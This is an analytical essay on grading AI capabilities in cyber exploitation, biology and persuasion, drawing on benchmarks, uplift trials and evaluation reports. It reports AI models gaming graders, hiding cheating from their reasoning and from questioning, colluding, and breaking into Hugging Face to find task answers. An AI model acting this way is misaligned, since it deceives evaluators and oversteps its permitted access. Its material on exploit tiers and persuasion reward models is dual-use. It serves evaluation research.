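Search and training both push a model towards whatever the grader rewards, and an automatic grader can work correctly and still check the wrong thing. Brumley, a Carnegie Mellon professor who is also chief AI and science officer at the security company Bugcrowd, gives the example of a model that crashes a program. The crash shows that the program has a flaw, but not that an attacker could use the flaw to read data or take control, which takes far more skill.

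Brumley therefore places cyber tasks on two scales. One is the difficulty of the target, from toy programs to hardened ones such as a browser's JavaScript engine. The other is what the agent does with a flaw, from finding it to running code of its choice. Crashing a hardened target and taking full control of a toy program are both successes, but an evaluator who counts them together learns little about either skill.

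### Graders that reward the easiest flaw

If a developer trains a model with a reward for any crash, and a program contains several flaws, as real programs often do, the model can earn the reward every time by finding the easiest one and never learn to look for the others. The developer could instead tell the model which flaw to find, but that makes the task much easier, because the model then has to search only one function, which may fit entirely in its context window, rather than a whole program. A grader that accepts only the named flaw will also reject any other genuine flaw the model finds.

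Unexpected flaws are common even in programs that experts wrote for a test. Brumley reports that half the hand-made programs in the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, contained flaws their designers did not know about. Agents in *CyberGym* sometimes triggered flaws other than the one they were asked to reproduce. Ten of these were previously unknown, and the agents' attempts also exposed 17 inadequate earlier fixes. A grader that checked only for the known flaw would have counted such discoveries as failures.

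Brumley's remedy is to have the agent audit the whole program and submit an input that demonstrates each flaw it finds. The grader runs every input, groups the ones that trigger the same flaw, and adds any new real flaws to its list. It then calculates *precision*, the share of submissions that demonstrate a real flaw, and *recall*, the share of the flaws on the list that the agent found.

For example, suppose the evaluator knows about flaws A and C. The agent submits four inputs. Two trigger A, one triggers an unknown flaw B, and one does nothing.

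| Grader | Result |
|---|---|
| Rewards any crash | Three rewards, two of them for the same flaw |
| Accepts only flaw A | Two rewards, and none for discovering B |
| Groups flaws and updates its list | A and B found out of A, B and C, so precision is 3/4 and recall is 2/3 |

Brumley says the two measures multiply but gives no complete formula. Simply multiplying them would give 0.5 here. If the agent had also sent twenty useless inputs, precision would fall to 3/24 and the product to about 0.08, so flooding the grader with guesses would lower the score.

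Simply multiplying precision by recall also has a problem. An agent that submitted a single input for A would have a precision of 1. If the list still contained only A and C, the agent's recall would be 1/2 and its score 0.5. The agent that discovered B would get the same score, because its discovery also made the list longer. Once B is on the list, the first agent's score falls to 0.33. Evaluators would therefore have to grade every agent against the same final list.

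Grouping crashes also takes judgement, because even with automatic grading an expert has to decide what counts as a different flaw. Brumley's team compares backtraces, which record the functions that were running when the program crashed, much as Microsoft and Apple sort crash reports. But one flaw can cause crashes in several places, and two flaws can cause a crash in the same place. The agent is rewarded repeatedly for one flaw if the rule separates crashes too readily, and gets nothing for a new flaw if the rule merges them too readily.

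### Sixteen steps between reaching a flaw and taking control

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) grades agents on 16 capabilities in five tiers instead of a single pass or fail. The agent receives one of 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, along with its fix, and has 300 turns to get as far as it can. The benchmark keeps V8's sandbox on, as Chrome does. The sandbox is a memory boundary meant to contain the damage from a flaw.

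| Tier | Capabilities | What the agent must show | How a program checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | Its input reaches the repaired code | Records which code ran |
| 4 | 3 | Its input triggers the flaw | Compares the flawed version with the fixed one |
| 3 | 4 | Controlled use of memory inside the sandbox | Sets a random challenge and checks the answer |
| 2 | 5 | Controlled use of memory outside the sandbox | Sets a random challenge and checks the answer |
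| 1 | 2 | Control of what the program does next, then running its own code | Looks for an effect that requires such control |

Grading takes between tens of milliseconds and a few seconds. The program repeats the higher-tier checks three times with new random values and gives credit only if the submission works every time. This makes it hard to pass with a lucky guess or a copied value. None of the 429 submissions in which the agent hardcoded a leaked or guessed value earned credit.

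The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached a tier in the best of three runs.

| Model | Reached the code | Triggered the flaw | Inside the sandbox | Outside the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
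| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A grader that counted only crashes would put GPT-5.5 not very far behind Mythos Preview. One that counted only full control would give the last four models zero, although Haiku 4.5 usually failed to trigger the flaw and the other three got as far as the sandbox. Partial credit shows where each model stopped, so a developer knows what to train next. It also helps during training, because attempts that all fall short of full control can still earn different rewards.

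Brumley has a commercial interest in this approach because Bugcrowd sells cyber training environments to AI developers. He says it supplies some developers with up to 10,000 a month, which is evidence that companies can produce automatically graded cyber tasks in large numbers.

### Different scores for GPT-5.5

Published accounts of GPT-5.5's results on ExploitBench disagree. In the paper, it exploited none of the 41 flaws to run its own code with the standard scaffold, and one with OpenAI's scaffold, Codex CLI. Brumley's May 2026 article for Bugcrowd reports two, as does The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*, which used the public leaderboard. But in a later talk, Brumley put the figure at 68%, or about 28 flaws, just below the 73% he gave for Mythos Preview.

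The paper's figures are the best documented, because the paper describes the scaffold, budget and number of runs behind them. The talk does not explain what changed. If the later runs had larger budgets or better scaffolds, much of the gap between the two models in the paper came from how thoroughly the researchers had elicited GPT-5.5's capabilities. An exact grader can't rule this out, because it checks only whether an attempt succeeded, not how hard the evaluator tried.

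### Capturing the flag another way

A captured flag doesn't show how the agent got it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) hid each flag where an agent could read it only by running code it had no permission to run, so capturing the flag does show a break-in. But GPT-5.5 used the intended flaw for only 120 of the 210 flags it captured, and Mythos Preview also often got in another way. Usually, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the intended one. Occasionally, it had decided that the intended flaw was unusable and searched elsewhere.

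The choice of grade changes the comparison between models. Mythos Preview captured 8% more flags than GPT-5.5, but it succeeded with the intended flaw 31% more often. The number of flags better indicates what an attacker could do, but a software company that wants to know how dangerous one flaw is needs to count only the successes that used the intended flaw.

Wang and colleagues used two AI judges for the stricter count. On 58 attempts that experts had also labelled, one judge agreed with the experts every time and the other 56 times. The judges agreed with each other on 294 of 313 flag captures, and people settled the rest. However, only the less accurate judge graded Mythos Preview's attempts. In both of that judge's known errors, it accepted an exploit that used the wrong flaw, so the model's count of 157 successes may be slightly too high.

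Wang and colleagues also switched off standard protections for their main results. When they switched the protections back on and reran the tasks each model had solved, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45, GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21, and the older GPT-5.4's from 54 to 3. The flag check was equally accurate in both conditions, but most of the original successes depended on the protections being off.

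### Models that cheat

A model can sometimes get a good grade with little hacking skill. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe what the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its own logs. They distinguish *solution contamination*, in which the model finds information that gives away the answer, from *grader gaming*, in which it exploits a gap in the scoring.

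On Cybench, 0.3% of the results that CAISI examined came from contamination, where models had found flags or walkthroughs on the internet. Gaming was more common on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, where it accounted for at least 4.8% of results. In one task CAISI describes, the model had to use a particular flaw to make a server stop responding. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead overloaded the server with data, and it passed because the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding.

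These rates are low, but failed attempts were much more common. Every model CAISI examined tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, and none succeeded. A long secret string therefore protects well against guessing, but not against a model that can look up the answer.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested for cheating on cyber tasks tried to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of runs. When asked, the models did not reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it.

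The most serious known case came in July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym when the models broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions to their tasks. OpenAI calls this reward hacking in its technical report. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, investigated independently and concluded that the models' main motive seemed to be understanding how the scorer worked, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*.

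The tasks themselves were part of the cause. Wang and colleagues had warned that some of the software flaws in their benchmark might be impossible to exploit, and OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

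OpenAI found that a model could become more likely to join in the cheating as its task got harder and it reasoned more. The large budgets that evaluators use to find out what a model can do also give it more time to look for a way around the task. This somewhat weakens the case for automatic graders, because evaluators have to check more carefully for cheating in the runs that are most informative about a model's limits.

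Training can then reinforce the cheating. In one earlier training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a positive reward. The copy was a correct answer, so checking the answer could not reveal the cheating. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating became more frequent over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

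### Old flaws and recent ones

Even without cheating, a model can earn its grade partly from what it already knows. The vulnerabilities in ExploitBench are public, and people have written about them. Lee and Brumley's random checks stop a model from pasting in fixed values from a published exploit, but the model can still use a technique it remembers. They point out that human researchers do this too.

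OpenAI had this concern when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a new set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public more recently. The scores below are from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | ExploitBench | Flaws from June to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5%, or 11.5% when it hit fewer limits |

The drop shows that a model with a perfect score on the older set can still have room to improve. Astra's lead over Sol also looks much larger on the recent flaws, where neither model is close to the maximum. Epoch AI similarly notes that the difference in exploit-writing between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was hard to see on benchmarks that both had nearly solved. The drop does not measure how much the models had memorised, because the new set also tests exploits against official releases of Chrome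 as well as V8, and some of its flaws may not allow the agent to run its own code at all.

Sol's two scores on the new set also qualify a conclusion in the ExploitBench paper. Lee and Brumley argued that most models stopped at the sandbox because of their reasoning, not the 300-turn limit, since failed runs did not cluster at the limit. That may be right for the models they tested, but OpenAI calls Sol's lower score an artefact of the same limit.

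### What usual graders leave out

Even an honest exploit of a recent flaw, with every protection on, is only part of an attack. An attacker may also need to avoid detection, keep access after the first break-in, and make the exploit work when the exact version of the software is uncertain. Lee and Brumley don't grade any of these, and they warn against reading ExploitBench scores as the rate at which real attacks would succeed.

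Stealth rarely affects a grade. A flag check gives the same result whether the agent worked quietly or set off every alarm. Tests also usually lack active defenders, as AISI's hardest cyber range did.

Most benchmarks allow retries, so their grades can overstate how well an agent would do against *one-shot targets*, which allow only one attempt. An agent in ExploitGym can have the target reset, and in ExploitBench it can submit as often as it likes and keep credit for every capability it has shown. Mythos Preview's 18 flaws come from the best of three runs, and on the typical flaw only two of the three succeeded, so a single run would have succeeded on about 12. Cheng and colleagues note that reliability is often critical for exploits that people buy and sell.

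The cost of the grader also excludes the expert work of building each task and confirming that it is solvable. Yan writes in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that reproducing and packaging one flaw for CVE-Bench takes 5 to 24 hours, so its 40 tasks would need 200 to 960 hours. Brumley says Lee checked by hand that all 41 flaws in ExploitBench were exploitable. ExploitGym is more than twenty times as large as ExploitBench, and not all of its tasks have a known solution, so some may be impossible.

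Somebody also has to read the transcripts of what the agents did. AISI reviews them manually for all its published capability evaluations, which it says slows down its results. *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* explains that CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used language models to search them, and people checked the successful cheating the models found.

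### Whether further checks can fill the gaps

Defenders of automatic grading can reply that evaluators can fix each of these omissions by adding a check. They have already added several. Lee and Brumley distinguish a crash from control with a series of tests that a program can run, and Wang and colleagues let evaluators switch on standard protections. For one-shot targets, evaluators need only forbid resets and report pass@1.

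After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI tested for cheating by taking the hardest ExploitGym tasks and adding tempting targets outside each task's scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went after these targets in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test is useful and easy to run, but it covers only the kinds of cheating its designers thought of.

Evaluators can also use real systems. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which sets a concrete goal on real software or hardware with no planted flaws. Astra left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest. Automatically graded cyber tasks can therefore be made far more realistic and still leave models room to improve.

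Stealth is harder to grade well. An evaluator could run detection software on a cyber range and fail any attempt that raises an alarm, which would cost little per attempt. But the score would measure whether the model can avoid that particular software, and a model trained against it for long enough might learn only what that software misses. Varying the software would help, although evaluators would still not know how well the result carried over to an organisation with different defences.

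The reply is weakest when the attacker faces active defenders. A human security team can respond to the attacker, but it is slow and expensive, and it can't repeat its work for thousands of attempts. A second model could play the defender cheaply, but the result would then depend on how well that model defends. A grade for a laboratory protocol similarly depends on how well a language-model judge understands biology, so cyber has little of its usual grading advantage here.

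More exact checks can also be narrower. Lee and Brumley's final check works only for V8 and rejects some exploits that achieve their effect in a different way. They acknowledge that ExploitGym's flag suits many kinds of target, but it also accepts break-ins that fall further short of what a real attacker would need. Designers have to choose between rejecting some working exploits and accepting some incomplete ones.

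Experts still need to review attempts, but an automatic check can greatly reduce how many they read. In the earlier hypothetical training run, experts would have charged about $5.1 million to grade all 204,800 attempts. If 1% of the attempts passed an automatic check and experts read only those, they would read 2,048 and charge about $51,000. The saving shrinks as the model improves and more attempts pass. At a 50% success rate, reading the 102,400 passing attempts would cost $2.6 million, so the developer would have to give experts only a sample or rely on a language model to review most of them. OpenAI also saw cheating increase at this stage.

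## What stands in for the missing grader in biology

No program can tell whether a laboratory protocol would work, but evaluators can still train a model on biology, as well as prompt it and ask experts to read what it writes. In 2025, alongside the cyber training that barely improved gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI trained the same model on biology, and its scores on many biology benchmarks rose substantially.

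### How far training took gpt-oss in biology

Wallace and colleagues trained the model without a laboratory, using reinforcement learning on proxy tasks such as sets of biology questions. They had the model search the web as it reasoned, because browsing had raised biology scores in OpenAI's earlier work. The training also stopped the model from refusing dangerous requests.

Training improved gpt-oss most clearly on long-form questions about biological threats, which a language model grades against detailed rubrics. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the approximate expert baseline of 20%. The trained version also scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on multiple-choice questions about tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that published papers leave out, but it scored below o3 on OpenAI's other biology benchmarks.

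Early experiments showed that gpt-oss was furthest behind experts at troubleshooting, which means finding the mistake in a protocol from a description of the failed result. Wallace and colleagues therefore added training tasks aimed at this skill, but the model still did not reach the expert baseline.

It is unclear how much biology the model learned, because a jump from zero on questions it used to refuse shows very little about what it learned in training. Wallace and colleagues first attribute the gains partly to the end of refusals and partly to greater biological capability, but when they compare the two domains, they write that most of the improvement came from the end of refusals and from browsing.

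Wallace and colleagues had the model answer each multiple-choice question several times and took the most common answer, but accuracy stayed flat as the number of votes grew. If a model picks the right one of four options 30% of the time and a particular wrong option 50% of the time, more votes only make the wrong option more likely to win.

An evaluator with the answer key could instead report pass@10, which would be 97% in this example, but blind guessing among four options would score 94%. A multiple-choice answer is as easy to check as a flag, but repeated sampling is more informative when the answer is a flag, because guessing almost never produces one.

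### Why the larger gain in biology is not decisive

This comparison seems to count against the view that automatic grading gives cyber its advantage. The same researchers trained the same model with the same software, and the model improved less in the domain with the exact grader.

The main sources of the biology gain were of little use in cyber. Part of that gain came from fewer refusals, which are also easy to grade, since a language model can usually tell whether an answer complies with a request.

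The biology tests relied on answer keys and rubrics too. If the view is right, training should raise scores on questions with an answer key, but a model should lag at writing protocols that work. The study did not test the second prediction because nobody carried out the trained model's protocols. The closest test was troubleshooting, where the model did lag.

The study shows that fine-tuning, as well as prompting, can elicit biological capabilities. It also suggests that how much a short round of fine-tuning helps depends heavily on what earlier training left undone. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively on agentic tasks, but its safety training had led it to withhold biological answers. Wallace and colleagues add that many harmful capabilities depend more on combining knowledge than on reasoning. A better grader would not help much with those, because it cannot reward a fact the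 model never learned.

### Graders at different distances from the laboratory

The table orders the available graders roughly from the furthest from a real outcome to the closest.

| Grader | What counts as success | What the grade leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | The model gives the recorded answer | Whether it could handle a problem nobody has written down |
| Language model with a rubric | The text contains what experts listed | Whether the procedure works |
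| Expert marking | A specialist judges that the procedure would work | Whether the specialist is right |
| Trial with people | Participants complete the task with the model's help | What more skilled users could do |
| Laboratory result | The experiment comes out as intended | Whether it would work in other hands |

An answer key that records the results of real experiments can be much closer to reality than its place in the table suggests. Most keys record what experts believe, and a good one takes a lot of work to write. For *TroubleshootingBench*, which OpenAI built for the gpt-oss study, scientists with doctorates wrote down protocols that they had used themselves and that were not available online. If they adapted a protocol from a publication, they had to change several steps. They then wrote three questions for each protocol, each introducing an error and describing what went wrong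 as a result.

The scientists submitted more than 100 protocols, and OpenAI kept 52 after quality checks. Another 12 experts then answered one question per protocol to set a baseline. OpenAI uses the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold. That is roughly the third-best expert's score, so a different group of 12 could have produced a noticeably different threshold. With 52 questions, a model's score near 50% also has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

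OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for a much stronger model. Astra often refuses such questions, so OpenAI also calculates an upper bound that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

| Test | Expert threshold | Astra's score | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, multiple choice | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
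| TroubleshootingBench, short answers | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |
| ProtocolQA, short answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |

Astra beats the experts at troubleshooting unpublished protocols but not the published ones in ProtocolQA. This is odd, because the unpublished ones should be harder for a model that has read much of the internet. The thresholds come from different groups of experts, which may explain some of the difference. ProtocolQA's answer key may also include only the error its designers inserted, so a model can lose marks for proposing a different sensible repair.

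### Answer keys made from experiments

For more advanced work, OpenAI has begun to use unpublished laboratory results from outside scientists. The model predicts the results, which it cannot have read, and a program scores the predictions.

These tests replaced two others whose automatic graders had faults. In one, a specialised prediction program scored the model's designs, and OpenAI expected it to become harder to tell whether a high score reflected real skill or imitation of the program's mistakes. The other used real measurements, but some versions of the model worked out from the name of a software variable that each question had exactly one right answer.

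Astra fell short of OpenAI's provisional threshold on all four current design tests. One test measures how much of the variation in a protein's function a model can predict. Astra scored 0.40 on it, compared with 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol and a threshold of 0.60. On two others it did about as well as Sol, although it was far better than Sol at writing exploits.

These tests have an exact, instant grader, yet the scores hardly moved, so such grading isn't sufficient for rapid progress. One reason may be a shortage of tasks. The protein test covers 411 variants of a single protein, whereas Xiaomi could train its model on tens of thousands of confirmed software flaws. Developers who want more biology tasks of this kind have to pay for more experiments, so biology's slow feedback also limits the number of tasks.

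Some computational biology avoids this limit because the whole task takes place on a computer. In one test by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, agents try to reproduce biological AI models from published papers. A version of Astra trained not to refuse reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol on the same six tasks. Other computational work depends more on judgement. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents must decide, for example, whether a pattern in the data reflects biology or noise.

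### Rubrics and the experts behind them

A written protocol has no measured result to check it against, so evaluators who want a quick grade need a rubric. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND tested an automatic grader on protocols that 11 language models wrote for common laboratory techniques. In preliminary checks, the grader scored answers about as well as human experts did. Persaud and colleagues say that firm conclusions need a more rigorous study, and they name the sequence of steps as one difficulty in writing rubrics. This difficulty is serious because a protocol can contain every correct step and still fail if two are in the wrong order.

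Their results also give the general-ability view some support, because scores on the protocols rose with the models' general reasoning ability.

In 2026, RAND reported that grading with a single rubric reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with its baseline automatic graders. The best version did at least as well as a small pilot group of human graders and took several orders of magnitude less time and money. But the human graders were not experts and the work was not specific to biology, so the results don't show that the grader could replace a virologist.

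AISI grades long scientific answers with a panel of language models that follow guidance written by experts, at what it calls minimal cost. In one version, another language model first criticises the draft, and the model under test revises it before the panel grades it. This gives the model some feedback along the way, but the feedback is much poorer than what a hacking agent gets from a computer system, because the critic can point out that two steps contradict each other but can't observe that the experiment failed.

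A language model that matched expert graders perfectly would also reproduce all their mistakes. When 36 virologists answered SecureBio's troubleshooting questions, their average accuracy was 22.1%. The scoring was strict, since an answer earned credit only if it identified every true statement and no false ones, but the low score is still a reason to be cautious about relying on expert opinion.

### When high scores stop being informative

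In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), written for Epoch AI, Ho and Berg reviewed the biological evaluations of eight AI companies. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Models had already passed the expert baseline on most public sets and were approaching perfect scores.

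Ho and Berg argue that a poor score on such a set is a good sign that a model adds little risk, while a good score is highly ambiguous. This is almost the reverse of a CTF, where success is the informative result and failure the ambiguous one. The difference comes from the proxy. A CTF requires the model to carry out an attack on a small scale, but a biology question tests only some of the knowledge that laboratory work would require. (A poor score is reassuring only if the evaluator elicited the model properly, which Ho and Berg's argument takes for granted.)

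Trials in which people write plans with a model's help are closer to real use, but outsiders often can't interpret the results. In Anthropic's trial for Claude Opus 4, the threshold for significant additional risk was five times the score of people who had only the internet. Those people scored 25%, which would put the threshold at 125%. Ho and Berg note that Anthropic had published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores.

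They concluded that answering the strongest sceptics would probably take trials in a physical laboratory. Two results from February 2026 suggest they were right. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with language models outperformed novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done at a computer. In the other study, which took place in a laboratory, the advantage mostly disappeared.

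### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation Active Site. Participants with little or no laboratory experience worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that model parts of a virology workflow. They received no protocols and no instruction beyond safety training. All of them could use the internet, but only a randomly chosen half could also use AI, namely the leading models of mid-2025 with safety classifiers off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

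| Outcome | With language models | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed the cell culture task, regular attenders only | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main result, in the first row, shows no significant effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with language models and 12% without.

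The trial was too small to rule out that the models helped. With only nine successes in total, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need roughly 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 13.2%.

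Less strict measures favour the models somewhat. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks after the fact and estimate that help from a model makes success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with language models was ahead on 21 of them. Partial credit shows progress that a pass-or-fail grade misses, as it does with the graded capabilities in *ExploitBench*.

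METR (2026) puts the cost of the trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says it took four people more than a year. The cost is comparable to that of a good benchmark, since METR gives $2.9 million for one leading set of biology questions and an estimated $0.4 million for another. But an evaluator can rerun a benchmark on a new model in hours, while four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks are still informative. They would be useful for that, but nobody could use them to choose between thousands of attempts or to train a model.

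### Why the novices did worse than the benchmarks implied

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. Benchmark questions use an expert's vocabulary and contain the relevant details, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The participants may also have been poor at eliciting what the models could do. For instance, 40 per cent of those with language models never uploaded a picture of their work. But participants who used the models more did not do better at cell culture, the one task with enough successes to check, so more use alone would probably not have closed the gap.

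The first explanation matters for elicitation because the novice also has to grade the model's advice. If a model gives good advice in some conversations and bad advice in others, a user who can't tell them apart gains little from asking again. Laboratory failures provide some feedback, but slowly and often without showing which step went wrong.

The advice was often wrong. SecureBio and RAND reanalysed the participants' conversations and notebooks, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes what happened in one of the core tasks. Participants had to choose materials from a supplied collection and a method for combining them, then carry out the work by hand. The original analysis counted 56 people in the language-model group as having requested the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) completed the task. Those figures made hands-on skill look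 like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong materials, then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 33 people used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of them also used a suitable method. If only those 29 could have succeeded, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%. This figure is probably too high for the whole group, because the other participants might have failed at the bench anyway, and people who chose well may have been more careful in general.

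Choosing the materials in the trial was a computational step with a known right answer, so a program could have graded it, and developers could have trained models on similar problems without a laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they cope better with badly written questions. They expect that future trials with newer models could find a larger effect. These findings support the substitute view for laboratory work that a person can do on paper. The hands-on work is still an obstacle, since 17 of the 29 people who chose the right materials failed anyway.

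As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as highly capable in biology, but it notes that further laboratory studies could change this conclusion. METR warns that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which made the tasks easier than they would be for someone starting from nothing, but they had only eight weeks and no outside help.

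### Using the laboratory itself as the grader

The most direct substitute for an automatic grader is to run the experiment and give the model the result. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts mathematics and program search, where checking an answer takes almost no time or money, with biomedicine, where each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question.

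Developers have nonetheless started to run searches with a measured outcome as the grader, which the simple claim about biology would rule out. Working with the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio, OpenAI had GPT-5 try to make a standard laboratory procedure more efficient over several rounds of experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes a more automated version, built with the company Ginkgo Bioworks, in which the model proposes experiments, an automated laboratory runs them, and the model uses the results to decide what to try next. This cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%.

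The number of laboratory tests is still tiny by software standards. 机器之心's *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes a project in which Anthropic's Claude generated 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours. After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of them, about one in 1,500, and 17 (8%) met the target for binding to another protein.

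More than nine in ten of the designs that passed the screening failed when tested, so the screening was a poor substitute for an experiment. Yet at a success rate of 8%, testing 50 designs would give a 98% chance of at least one that works, if the results are independent. A rough automatic filter followed by a small number of real tests can therefore be enough when the aim is a single success. To learn how much the filter contributed, the researchers would also need to test a random sample of the designs it rejected.

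This approach suits problems where a program can produce a rough score and one quick experiment can show whether a solution works. A long laboratory protocol meets neither condition, because it can fail at any of many steps and each full attempt may take weeks. The approach also requires access to a laboratory, which an attacker may not have.

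## What it takes to train or select for persuasion

Evaluators can measure persuasion by asking people what they think before and after a conversation with a model, which is much faster than testing a protocol in a laboratory. But the answers are noisy, because people start from different views, their ratings drift for reasons unrelated to the conversation, and nobody can observe what the same person would have said after a different conversation. A single conversation therefore gives evaluators very little evidence of how persuasive a model is, whereas in a cyber test they can tell whether a single attempt succeeded by checking whether the model captured the flag.

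Research ethics further limit what evaluators can measure. Participants have to give consent, and evaluators can't reward a model for talking people into something harmful, so they measure opinions on ordinary policies or small gifts to charity instead. An attacker could ignore these rules and collect outcomes without consent. The attacker may therefore have a better grader than the evaluator for persuasion, whereas both have much the same grader for cyber.

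### How many people a small effect takes

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether one version of a model is more persuasive than another. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where σ is the standard deviation of people's answers and δ is the difference to detect. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, detecting a 1-point difference takes about 6,300 people per group. The table assumes nine minutes per conversation.

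| Difference to detect | People per group | Conversation time, both groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.63 points | 15,800 | 4,700 hours |
| 1 point | 6,300 | 1,900 hours |
| 2.32 points | 1,200 | 350 hours |
| 10 points | 63 | 19 hours |

Asking people for their views beforehand reduces the sample needed. If their first and second answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first cuts the sample from 6,300 people to about 2,300. But that is only enough to compare two versions, and a search over ten prompts would need about 23,000 people.

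### A reward model built from 56,283 conversations

The main test of whether evaluators can pay to obtain a reward signal for persuasion is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. Adults in the UK spent an average of nine minutes discussing a political issue with one of 19 models, and rated their agreement with a policy before and after the conversation. The three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but Hackenburg and colleagues count 42,357 different people because some took part more than once.

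The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. They cut each conversation off after every turn and trained the model to predict from each partial conversation how persuasive the whole one would be. In the later experiments, the persuading model drafted 12 or 20 replies at each turn, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest. This is best-of-n sampling at every turn, and it doesn't change the persuading model itself.

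They also tried supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 conversations that had changed people's opinions more than their starting views and backgrounds would predict. Separately, they compared eight prompts.

| Method | Tested on | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model | Open-weight models | 7.3 points | 2.32 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Open-weight models | 7.3 points | 0.26 (not significant) |
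| Choosing replies with the reward model | Commercial models | 9.8 points | 0.63 |
| Best prompt instead of a basic one | All models | 8.3 points | 2.29 |

So money can buy a reward for persuasion, as the substitute view predicts, and that reward works on real people. The conversations took roughly 8,400 hours of participants' time, which would cost about £100,000 at the £12 an hour that some of the same researchers paid in a later study. That is less than a tenth of what the laboratory trial with 153 novices cost.

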